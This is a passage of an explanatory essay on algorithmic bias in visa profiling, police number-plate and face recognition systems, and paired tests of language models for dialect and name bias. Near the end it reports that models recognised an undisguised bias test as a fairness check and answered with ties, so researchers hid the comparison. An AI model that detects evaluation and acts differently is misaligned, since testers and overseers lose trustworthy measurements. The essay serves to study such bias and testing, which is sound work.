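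SigmaRed's *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), an audit the ministry commissioned, describes the rules for creating profiles. A profile combines several characteristics and must be based on at least 200 past applications. The ministry looks at the group's refusal rate and its "hit" rate. A hit seems to mean that a partner agency, such as the immigration service or the border police, holds relevant information. Officials told Lighthouse Reports that they check, for instance, whether people of the same nationality have tried to claim asylum.

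| Profile | Past refusals | Hits |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | Under 5% | Under 0.25% |
| Opportunity | Under 2.5% | 0.25% to 0.5% |
| Risk | Over 16% | 1% to 5% |
| Risk | Any | Over 5% |

The software combines the profile with any information about the individual, their host and their employer, and assigns the application to a fast, regular or intensive track. The median processing time is 6 days on the fast track, 7 on the regular track and 13 on the intensive track.

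For groups with a hit rate between 1% and 5%, the refusal rate determines whether they become a risk profile. A group with hits on 2% of its applications and a refusal rate of 15% is not a risk profile, but it becomes one if officers get slightly stricter and refuse 17%, even though the group's behaviour has not changed. The closer checks that follow may lead to more refusals, a feedback loop that SigmaRed itself warns of. The loop is weaker than in the British visa tool, because refusals alone cannot turn a group with few hits into a risk profile. But the ministry uses five years of data, so one strict year can affect later applicants for years.

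As of March 2023, officers refused 33% of applications on the intensive track and 3.5% on the normal one. As with the British tool, the gap alone doesn't prove that the track itself leads to refusals.

### An audit that ruled out error rates

SigmaRed did not calculate false positive or false negative rates. It argued that the software only sorts applications into predefined groups and makes no predictions, so "there is no concept of a wrong grouping".

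That argument would exempt almost every tool that advises an official. COMPAS doesn't decide cases either, but researchers have calculated its error rates many times. A profile labelled "risk" implies that its members are more likely to break the rules, so an applicant who fits the profile but would have gone home on time is a false positive in the ordinary sense. SigmaRed seems to accept this later, when it recommends that the ministry monitor the number of "misclassifications".

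Selective labels are a better reason for leaving out error rates, since nobody can observe whether a refused applicant would have overstayed. Error rates are still meaningful, but this makes them hard to estimate. The ministry could at least check how many people in risk profiles received a visa and then caused no hits.

### Past refusals as a yardstick

SigmaRed instead compared each group's share of risk profiles with its share of past refusals. It divided the percentage of one group in risk profiles by the percentage of another to get a disparate impact ratio, then divided that by the ratio of the two groups' refusal rates. If the result was between 0.8 and 1.2, it found no disproportionate discrimination.

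Before the second step, the ratio varied widely between nationalities, with an average of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 7.8. After it, the average was close to 1 and the standard deviation was 0.064. Yemenis, who made about 0.12% of applications, were the only nationality outside the range. Their ratio was roughly 1.38, so they were in risk profiles about 38% more often than expected from their refusals. SigmaRed found no problem for sex, age or marital status, except that the ratio was higher for Yemeni women than for Yemeni men.

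It is hardly surprising that dividing by refusals removes most of the difference, because the ministry uses refusals to create the profiles. The test mainly checks whether the software's output is proportional to its input. If past refusals were biased, the test accepts the bias as normal. In this invented example, applicants from two countries are equally likely to break the rules, but officers have been four times as strict with country A:

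| | Country A | Country B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would break the rules | 5% | 5% | 1 |
| Past refusals | 20% | 5% | 4 |
| In a risk profile | 40% | 10% | 4 |
| Risk profiles relative to refusals | | | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |

Applicants from A face intensive checks four times as often for no good reason, yet the test gives a perfect result of 1. If the ministry reduced A's share of risk profiles to 20%, the ratio would fall to 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Under SigmaRed's range, the fairer system would then count as biased.

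The comparison makes sense only if officers' past decisions were fair. If they were, groups that submit more forged documents, for example, should appear in more risk profiles. Lighthouse Reports cites a 2022 study, commissioned by the ministry, that found structural racism in the ministry's internal culture. The study does not prove that visa officers discriminated, but it gives some reason to doubt that their decisions were fair, so an audit cannot assume that they were.

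Hits would probably be a better measure than refusals, because they depend less on visa officers' opinions. But they are not neutral either, since the border police may check some nationalities more often than others.

SigmaRed also tested whether the relationship between risk profiles and refusals had changed between 2022 and 2023. This test can reveal a new bias but would miss one that was the same in both years. In SigmaRed's hypothetical example, 20% of Asian men are in risk profiles and officers refuse 2%, and the next year the figures rise to 22% and 2.2%. SigmaRed concludes that the algorithm is fair to Asian men because the ratio is still ten to one, without checking whether other groups have the same ratio.

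Yemenis were again the only group outside the range, with a ratio of 0.525. SigmaRed treats this as further evidence of bias against them. However, its charts are labelled "2023 vs 2022". If it divided the 2023 figure by the 2022 figure, a ratio below 1 means that Yemenis' share of risk profiles fell relative to their refusals.

SigmaRed did not test groups with 200 applications or fewer, and says that this excluded a significant number of nationalities and age groups potentially affected by bias. The exclusion is reasonable because such small samples can easily mislead, but it means that the audit cannot rule out bias affecting those groups.

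### Whether the track changes the decision

The ministry's case depends heavily on whether the software affects only how long officers spend on an application or also whether they approve it. SigmaRed tried to find out by weighting the data, much as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai did with the COMPAS scores. To compare people who differ only in their profile, it gave extra weight to applicants whose profile was unusual for their nationality, sex, age, marital status, occupation, purpose of travel and place of application.

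By this method, an opportunity profile raised the chance of approval by 87 percentage points. That is hard to believe, because an effect that large would mean at most 13% of applicants with a risk profile succeeded, whereas 67% of applications on the intensive track succeeded in March 2023.

The method probably failed because the ministry builds the profiles from the same characteristics that SigmaRed used as controls. If every unmarried Nepalese man of a certain age who applies for a tourist visa has a risk profile, SigmaRed cannot compare these men with similar men who have none. SigmaRed reports an AUC of 0.98 as a sign that its model is reliable. If this figure measures how well the controls predict a person's profile, it is a warning sign, because hardly anyone could have had the other profile.

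SigmaRed sensibly concludes that it cannot tell whether the link is causal, since officers also consider factors missing from the data, such as an applicant's funds. But elsewhere in the report, it assumes the software plays no causal role and infers that any bias against Yemenis mostly makes them lose time.

It recommends an experiment in which the ministry would label some good applications as high-risk and see whether officers refuse more of them. This would work, but some applicants might lose a visa they deserved. The ministry could learn much the same by moving a random selection of applications from the intensive track to the regular one. It could also compare groups just above and just below the 16% refusal threshold, which should be similar except for their profile.

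### The ministry's defence

The ministry calls the algorithm's impact "minimal" in *Information Supported Decision*, a public entry in the Algorithm Register that was last changed in March 2025 and lists the system as in use. It argues that an officer makes every decision, that visa conditions are the same for everyone, and that a profile is never a ground for refusal. It also says it compares officers' decisions with the software's advice to make sure officers do not follow it blindly. Officials told Lighthouse Reports that the system reduces caseworkers' own bias, and that three experts had found the use of nationality proportionate and not discriminatory.

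The ministry's internal data protection officer disagreed. According to documents that Lighthouse Reports obtained, the officer had warned of possible discrimination since at least 2021 and advised the ministry to "immediately stop profiling visa applicants" partly on the basis of nationality.

Some of the ministry's argument is sound. Officers cannot examine every application equally closely, and without software they might rely on cruder prejudices. Requiring a legal ground for refusal also protects applicants, but less than it seems to, because an officer who searches longer is more likely to find a ground, such as weak evidence about the purpose of the trip. And a Surinamese man who waits a week longer because other Surinamese men were refused visas has been treated worse because of his nationality, even if he gets his visa. Whether the benefits justify this unequal treatment is a legal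 question, which SigmaRed's assignment explicitly excluded.

### Number plates and police profiles

The Dutch police also use profiles, in a program called iTrechter. Cameras along main roads read the number plates of passing cars, and the program looks for patterns that match known criminal behaviour. If it finds a match, officers use their experience to decide whether to act. A match alone does not entitle them to use police powers.

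In its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined how one police team uses the program. It checked 48 risks and found that the police manage most of them at least partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile in advance, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination. No profile may run for more than a year, whereas OxRec ran for more than seven years on the same weights.

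The police guard less well against indirect discrimination. The Court of Audit warns that they may wrongly check some groups more often because the behaviour in a profile is also common among innocent members of those groups. For example, a profile for drug couriers might flag cars that cross the border several times a week, including those of people with family on the other side. The police approval procedure does not cover this risk, and the police have not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires.

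The police say they refine a profile when they notice such a pattern. But the Court of Audit found that they do not track the results of hits, so they cannot say how many they follow up or how many of those reveal a crime. Officers therefore have to rely on memory to notice that a profile keeps leading them to stop the wrong people. If the police recorded each stop and its result, they could compare how often stops of different groups reveal no crime.

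## Tests and failures of face recognition by police and at borders

Face recognition is easier to test than a risk score, because two photographs either show the same person or they don't. Laboratories can therefore measure how often the software is wrong for each demographic group, but not what officers do with a wrong match, which mattered at least as much in the known wrongful arrests.

### From a photograph to a match

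Face recognition software uses a neural network to turn each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and gives each pair of templates a similarity score. The system's owner chooses the threshold score for a match (Grother, *Face Recognition*, 2026). Patrick Grother tests the technology at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Suppose a face recognition system gives two photographs of Anna a similarity score of 0.93, and a photograph of Anna and one of a stranger a score of 0.78. A threshold of 0.80 separates the two pairs correctly, but a threshold of 0.75 would also match Anna with the stranger. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) states that each developer uses its own scale and that similarity scores are not probabilities, so a score of 0.78 does not mean a 78% chance that the faces belong to the same person.

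At a passport gate, the software makes one comparison, between the traveller and the passport photograph. If the false match rate is one in a million, one impostor in a million gets through. A police search compares the suspect's face with every face in a database, and each comparison is another chance of a false match. With a false match rate of f and N faces, the search should produce about N × f wrong candidates, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^N. For a rate of one in a million, this gives:

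| Faces in the database | Expected wrong candidates | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 180,000 | 0.18 | 16% |
| 19 million | 19 | Almost 100% |

Britain's Police National Database holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Multiplying the false match rate for one-to-one comparisons by the number of photographs gives only a rough estimate of how many false matches a search could produce, because some pairs of strangers look far more alike than others and some search software does not simply repeat the one-to-one comparison.

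Investigators often use no threshold and ask for the most similar faces, perhaps the top 50, so the software always returns somebody. If the suspect isn't in the database, every name on the list is wrong, but the person at the top may still look a lot like the suspect.

### Why error rates differ between groups

Misses, where the software fails to match two photographs of the same person, come largely from poor photographs. Examples in NIST's *FRTE Demographics* are underexposed dark skin, overexposed fair skin, and cameras not adjusted for very tall or short people.

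False match rates vary by group even when the photographs are excellent. One possible cause is training data with too few faces from a group. A network trained on few West African faces may not have learned which details distinguish them, so it gives two West African strangers similar templates and a high score. Bad photographs can also cause false matches. Grother shows that images of 32 by 24 pixels can produce high scores for different people.

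His slides give an example of one algorithm, tested at a fixed threshold on pairs of different men aged 20 to 35. It wrongly matched about 1 in 24,000 pairs of men born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana, a rate 15 times as high.

An overall error rate can hide such a gap. If 90% of comparisons had the Polish rate and 10% had the Ghanaian rate, the average would be about 1 in 9,800, which describes neither group. The 10% with the Ghanaian rate would produce 63% of the false matches.

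The argument for a single threshold in bail decisions therefore does not carry over to face matching. Corbett-Davies and Goel assumed that a given score indicates the same risk for everyone, but the same similarity score is weaker evidence of identity for a Ghanaian man than for a Polish one. A separate threshold for each group could correct this in principle, but NIST points out that a system usually cannot adjust its threshold according to who is in the photograph.

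### American tests since 2019

The best-known study, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), used 18.27 million images of about 8.5 million people. In a later summary, NIST described the differences in miss rates between demographic groups as small when people cooperated with the photographer, but the differences in false match rates as "massive". False matches were more common among women and among people from Africa and East Asia. Some Chinese algorithms had higher false match rates for Europeans, which is consistent with training data affecting accuracy. Some algorithms for searching databases showed little difference in false positives between groups.

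The much higher error rate of nearly 35% often cited for black women comes from software that guesses a person's sex. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* quotes the 2019 report's criticism that this research did not test face recognition. The association represents companies that sell the technology, but the criticism is correct.

Accuracy has since improved greatly. In 2026 Grother put his 2004 portrait into a database of 12 million other people, and ten algorithms could find it from photographs in which his face was heavily shadowed or turned fully sideways. He says a leading algorithm will now succeed every time if the database contains a fairly recent picture and the search photograph has only limited flaws. Errors still occur with very poor images, children's faces, injuries and long gaps between photographs.

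The gaps between groups have narrowed much more in some products than in others. In examples from NIST's 2025 guide, one algorithm produced false positives about 200 times as often in searches for East Asian women as in searches for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as often in searches for West African women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than 3 times that of Eastern European women.

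NIST cautions that these ratios depend on who is in the test database, which contained 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If most false matches occur between people in the same group and rise in proportion to the group's size, adjusting for size lowers the ratio for East Asian women from 200 to about 60 and raises the ratio for West African women from 19 to about 50. This rough calculation suggests that the software performed about equally badly on both groups, and that the raw figures understated the problem for West African women.

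The level of bias varies between face recognition products, so an agency can buy software with fairly small gaps. Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk, and the British police provide an example.

### The test of Britain's police database

British police search the Police National Database around 25,000 times a month for faces from security cameras, phones and social media. In December 2025, the Home Office published a test of the software, which is made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory reused a 2022 set of photographs of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). The volunteers came from acting agencies and the police cadets. The test database had equal numbers of men and women and of Asian, black and white people.

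When a volunteer was in the database and the laboratory set no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for volunteers who were not in the database. The false positive rate here is the share of those searches that returned someone anyway:

| Threshold | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
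| White women | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Right person found, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

Black women had by far the highest rates, while black men had lower rates than Asian men. The combined rate for black people, 5.5% at a threshold of 0.80, hides this difference between the sexes. At the same threshold, the rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2%) than for those over 41 (0.1%).

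The table also shows why a match is less reliable for some people. Suppose police search for 1,000 black women and 1,000 white men at a threshold of 0.75, and half of each group are in the database. For the black women, the software would find the right person in about 498 searches and return a stranger in about 193 others, so 28% of its top matches would be wrong. For the white men, under 2% would be wrong.

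Some of these figures are imprecise. The test included only 60 black women, and several photographs of the same woman are not independent evidence. The rate for black people at 0.80 was more than 100 times the rate for all white people, but that ratio is unreliable because the white rate, 0.04%, probably represents a single false match. Still, the laboratory found that the gaps between white people and the other two groups, and between black women and black men, were much too large to be due to chance.

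The real database is about 100 times the size of the test one, so false positives should be more common at any threshold. Its ethnic mix is also different, and police often search with worse photographs. The laboratory's results are therefore good evidence that the software performs unequally across groups, but they don't reliably predict how many false candidates police see.

### Who ends up on the list

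A false positive mostly harms the stranger whose custody photograph the software wrongly returns, since the person in the search photograph remains unidentified. The software usually returns someone of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the search photograph, so who police search for affects who is at risk of a false match.

The laboratory estimated this effect for a threshold of 0.70. If police searched for all six groups equally often, 37% of the false top candidates would be black women. If searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales, the share would be 9%. The laboratory concludes that the choice of whom to search for can have a larger effect than the algorithm's bias.

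That is true of the totals, but the algorithm still matters. Black women account for about 1% of the arrests in that calculation, but their share of false candidates is nine times their share of searches. White men account for 69% of the searches and 29% of the false candidates.

### How the police and the Home Office responded

The Home Office acknowledged that "in a limited set of circumstances" the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly. It did not name the threshold that police used, but said the setting found the right person in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software reached 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below. If the Home Office's figure comes from this test, police were using a threshold at which at least about one in ten searches for black women who were not in the database returned someone else.

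The Home Office has bought a new algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups. The old algorithm also had such a setting, by the laboratory's statistical test, so the gap depended partly on which setting officials chose. At a setting of 0.85, the differences in false positives were not statistically significant, and the software found 96.8% of black people and 96.9% of white people. Raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 would have made it miss fewer than 2 more people in every 100, at least with photographs as good as those in the test.

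Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the version in use dates from 2020 and Cognitec has updated the software several times since. The test came five years after the Court of Appeal, in the *Bridges* case, criticised a Welsh police force for not checking its face recognition for bias. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only a week before publication. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier.

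The Home Office and the police say that human checks protect the public. A trained operator looks at the candidates, an investigating officer reviews any match, and both must treat it as intelligence to follow up rather than as evidence. Police have reissued the training, and the Home Office has asked the police inspectorate for an inspection. Human checks may well remove most false candidates, but the laboratory did not test these checks. Reviewers could also find it harder to reject false matches between the same faces that the software confuses.

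Live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, has a better record. The laboratory tested the NEC software used in London and South Wales in 2023. At a threshold of 0.60, it found no significant difference between ethnic groups and, with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, a false match for one person in 6,000, according to Computer Weekly. But Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that a significant imbalance affecting black people appeared at the slightly lower thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56.

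London's Metropolitan Police used the 0.60 threshold in 2024–25, and 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts were correct, according to POST, Parliament's science advice office. The ten false alerts are too few to compare ethnic groups reliably.

### Wrongful arrests in the United States

When human checks fail, police can arrest the wrong person. *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* (Yu and Wessler, April 2026), by lawyers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), names 14 people in the United States whom police wrongly arrested after a false match.

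One is Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. In late 2019 and early 2020, a woman withdrew thousands of dollars from other people's accounts at banks in Maryland. A bank investigator sent the woman's picture to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name.

The investigator told police in one county that the identification came from face recognition, but did not say who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the first county's case. This made a face recognition lead from an unknown person look like an independent identification. According to Yu and Wessler, detectives compared the photographs themselves but never checked whether Williams had been in Maryland. She spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped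 the last charges.

In at least seven of the cases, police put the match into a photo line-up. A witness who picks the match adds little independent evidence, because the software chose that face from perhaps millions for its likeness to the suspect. The other five people in the line-up are chosen with less care. As the ACLU of Minnesota explains, the match will probably look more like the suspect than the others do, so a witness may pick it even if it is the wrong person.

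Officers also overlooked facts that should have stopped them from making arrests. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man New York police were looking for. In Robert Dillon's case in Florida, a licence-plate search had found no sign of his car near the restaurant in question, and he lived five hours away. Police left this out of their warrant application, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*.

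Most of these details come from the lawyers of the people arrested, and the courts have not yet tested all of them. However, an independent investigation by the Washington Post found similar conduct. According to the Online Journalism Awards' summary, *Arrested by AI*, 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own rules. The reporters had detailed records from only 23 departments, according to an extract on Slashdot. Fifteen out of 23 is too many to blame on a few careless detectives, though departments that keep such records may not be typical.

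A written rule that a match is only a lead does not guarantee that officers will treat it as one. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had such a rule when a detective had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed and wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not decided the case.

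Under a settlement with Robert Williams, another man on the ACLU's list, Detroit police can no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition match and a photo line-up.

### What the known cases can support

Counts of wrongful arrests vary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine as of March 2026. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) reports 15 in June. Osorio was not on the ACLU's April list.

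The true number is probably higher than the 15 known cases. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 investigations and found that many people never learn that software led police to them. People cannot challenge a match they don't know about, and those who plead guilty to get out of jail will not appear on any list of false arrests. Calculating an error rate would also require knowing how many searches police ran and how many led to arrests.

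Most of the people in the known cases are black. One possible reason is that many algorithms have had higher false match rates for black people in laboratory tests. Police may also search for black suspects more often, databases of arrest photographs may contain more black people, and officers may demand less evidence before arresting black suspects.

Suppose that 10 of 15 wrongly arrested people were black. If half of all searches were for black suspects, chance alone would produce 10 or more black people among the 15 about 15% of the time. If a quarter of searches were for black suspects, that would happen less than once in 1,000 times. Without the number of searches by race, the cases cannot show whether a search for a black suspect is more likely to end in a wrongful arrest, let alone whether the software is the reason.

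The cases are much better evidence about procedure. Even one shows that a detective, a witness and a judge can all fail to stop a false match, and many departments have made the same mistakes. The cases also weaken the Home Office's assurance that human review is enough, although British police may follow their rules more carefully than these departments did.

### Phone scans by immigration agents

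American immigration agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people they encounter and search for their faces in several government databases. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes its use in Minnesota early in 2026, during an operation that led to about 4,000 arrests by the City of Minneapolis's estimate. Agents did not know people's immigration status when stopping them, so they also collected identifying information about citizens.

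The article argues that the app, Mobile Fortify, exposes black migrants to more misidentification and wrongful detention. It gives no error rate or count of false matches for the app. Its source for the claim that face recognition is less accurate on darker skin is the research on guessing people's sex. NIST's results would support that claim better, but they vary too much between algorithms to show how this app performs.

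The conditions in which photographs are taken are another concern. Grother says face recognition works within limits on pose, lighting and sharpness, and a person stopped in the street may be turning away or standing in shadow. Phone photographs can still work well. In the British test, Cognitec's software ranked the right person first for 1,133 of 1,135 smartphone pictures taken indoors and outdoors, but the volunteers were cooperating and the photographer retook any blurred picture.

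An agent might also stop more people of one ethnic group. Even an app with equal error rates would then produce more false matches in that group. To separate the effect of unequal stops from that of unequal error rates, researchers would need the number of scans, matches and confirmed errors by ethnicity.

### CBP One and darker skin

From January 2023 to January 2025, migrants in Mexico used CBP One, an app from US Customs and Border Protection, to book appointments at official border crossings. They had to submit a live photo of their face. Early in 2023, asylum seekers and aid workers reported that the app repeatedly rejected photos of people with darker skin, particularly Haitians and Africans.

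This would be a failure to accept a face at all, rather than a false match, which confuses one person with another. A traveller rejected at a passport gate can usually try again or go to an officer, but for a migrant who needed the app to get an appointment, a rejected photograph could mean more weeks of waiting in a dangerous border town.

The reports are plausible because underexposing dark skin is known to cause missed matches and could also make a face harder to detect. But the evidence is testimony, and migrants of all backgrounds complained of crashes and too few appointments. Old phones or weak connections could have caused some of the rejections. The agency could have checked by comparing how often the app rejected photographs from different nationalities, or by photographing volunteers with a range of skin tones on cheap phones in poor light.

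## Controlled tests of language models on legal and immigration decisions

A risk score uses a fixed list of factors, but a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work from a whole statement or case file. It may therefore respond to details that no official chose as inputs, such as a defendant's grammar. Researchers test for this by giving a model two versions of the same text that differ in a detail such as dialect or name. Recent tests have found large gaps between dialects but small ones between names, and some of the name gaps favour minority groups. Few of these tests resemble the work of a court or immigration office.

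### How a model picks up associations from text

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. This training doesn't use a table of past cases with recorded outcomes such as rearrest, but the model can still learn to associate a group with crime without anyone labeling the group as criminal. If words like "suspect" appear more often near one group's names or ways of speaking than near another's, the model predicts better by giving those words a higher probability when the same names or speech appear.

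Developers then filter the text and train the model on people's ratings of its answers, which reduces slurs and openly racist statements. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, argue that subtler associations survive because common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach a model to treat speakers of different dialects equally. A model can learn to avoid calling black people aggressive when a question mentions race, yet still give "aggressive" a higher probability after a sentence in a dialect that many black Americans speak.

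Some safeguards may add to the problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated filters for quality and toxicity disproportionately remove African American language, which makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. It also cites evidence that reward models, which rate answers during training, often give higher scores to mainstream white English.

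### Changing one detail at a time

In a paired test, researchers write two versions of a case that differ in one detail, such as a name, dialect, nationality or stated race, and compare the model's answers. The evidence is the same in both versions, so the researchers don't need to know whether the defendant later reoffended, and biased arrest records cannot distort the comparison.

In this invented example, a model recommends detention or release in 500 bail cases, once with name A on the file and once with name B:

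| Model's answers | Cases |
|---|---|
| Detain under both names | 200 |
| Detain only under name A | 35 |
| Detain only under name B | 15 |
| Release under both names | 250 |

The model detains 235 people under name A (47%) and 215 under name B (43%), a gap of 4 points. Only the 50 cases where the answer changed are evidence about bias. The model detains 35 of these people only under name A and 15 only under name B. If the name made no difference, the split should be about even, and one this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

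Language models usually pick words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Researchers repeat each prompt many times or turn the randomness down. Repetition makes the result for each case more reliable, but 1,000 answers about one burglary are little evidence of how the model would handle a fraud case.

### The dialect experiments

Hofmann and colleagues compared African American English with Standardised American English. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into Standardised American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They also used unpaired tweets in each dialect. None of the prompts mentioned race.

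Researchers tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one task, the prompt said that a person was accused of an unspecified crime and gave a tweet as the person's statement. The researchers compared the probabilities of the words "convicted" and "acquitted", corrected for how likely each word was without the tweet, and counted the more likely word after this correction as the verdict. In a second task, the prompt said that the person had committed first-degree murder, and the choice was between a life sentence and a death sentence.

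The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They chose a death sentence 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. The conviction gap appeared in every model tested, but the researchers had to leave out T5 because its vocabulary lacks the two verdict words. The gap in death sentences appeared in every model except one version of T5.

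The models gave very different answers when the prompt named a race. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), lists the adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with black people: passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For speakers of African American English, the list was suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant.

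Hofmann and colleagues also compared GPT-3, which had no training on human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which did. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives linked with black people rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For adjectives linked with African American English, it stayed at about −1. This is only one pair of models, but the result fits the explanation that feedback training changes a model's statements about race but not its associations with the dialect. Larger models were better at processing African American English but more prejudiced against its speakers.

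To check whether the models penalise any non-standard writing, the researchers also tested Appalachian English and texts with random errors. They found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against errors could adequately explain the results.

The conviction rates themselves mean little, because a court whose only evidence was an unrelated tweet would have to acquit everyone. Hofmann and colleagues left out real evidence to isolate the effect of dialect, so the experiment cannot show how much dialect would matter alongside evidence such as a fingerprint or an alibi. The pooled rates also mostly describe old models, since GPT-2 and RoBERTa were used in 36 of the 48 combinations of model, text set and prompt.

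### Dialect and names in newer models

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. He wrote 35 short texts in both dialects and asked yes-or-no questions about them. The table shows how the share of "yes" answers changed when the text was in African American English:

| Question | Average change, in points | Models with a change in this direction |
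|---|---|---|
| Professional tone? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Educated speaker? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Intelligent? | −18 | 16 of 19 |
| Angry? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

Professional tone depends partly on style, and many employers would presumably give the same answer. The gap in hireability is harder to excuse because both texts have the same content.

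Names had much smaller effects, and for hiring the effects were in the opposite direction. All 19 models rated people with black-sounding names as more hireable than people with white-sounding names, by 3 points on average, and people with Arab names by 8 points. Some stereotypes remained. For example, 18 of the 19 models described people with black-sounding names as aggressive more often, but only by about 1 point, and the difference was statistically significant in one model.

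Törnberg suggests that developers have overcorrected for name-based hiring bias because it is the easiest kind to check. This is plausible, though he did not compare models before and after such a correction. An agency that tested only names could conclude that its model was fair, or even favored minorities, and miss the dialect gap. Deleting names from the files would not close that gap, because people's own words would still reveal their dialect.

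The format of the question can also affect how much bias a model shows. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The gap in ratings between dialects grew when both tweets appeared in the same prompt, although less consistently in other versions of one model. The gap grew further when the prompt named the dialect.

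Kondapally and colleagues present the effect of naming the dialect as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier study, but the two tests differ. The earlier study named a race without showing any dialect, while the later one added a label to text written in the dialect. Separate ratings are closer to what a court does, because a judge normally sentences one person at a time. Side-by-side ratings are closer to a triage tool that decides which applications to examine first.

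The clearest null result comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which looked in hiring, lending and medical triage for a reversal previously found in charitable aid. In the earlier test, *FairFund-Bench* (2026), models favoured minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking several together. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and changed only the applicants' names.

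None of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Applicants with black-sounding names were rated 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the aid study, and the gap in shortlisting was 0.2 points. An applicant's place in the list mattered at least as much as any demographic difference.

Vohra and Ravikiran also asked the models what an undisguised request was for, and 89% of the answers said it was a check for fairness or bias. The models ranked applicants equal whenever only the name differed, but they did the same when only a hobby differed, so those ties are not evidence of fairness. The researchers therefore hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, and almost no answers then mentioned bias. They still found no significant gap, although the hidden test was too imprecise in lending and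 triage to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the aid study.

### Sentencing and bail

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test on court cases. The researchers took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one fact at a time, which produced 177,100 versions. The facts included the defendant's sex and wealth, and procedural details such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. Sixteen models then proposed prison sentences. The researchers excluded offences where a changed fact could be legally relevant, as the defendant's occupation could be in a bribery case.

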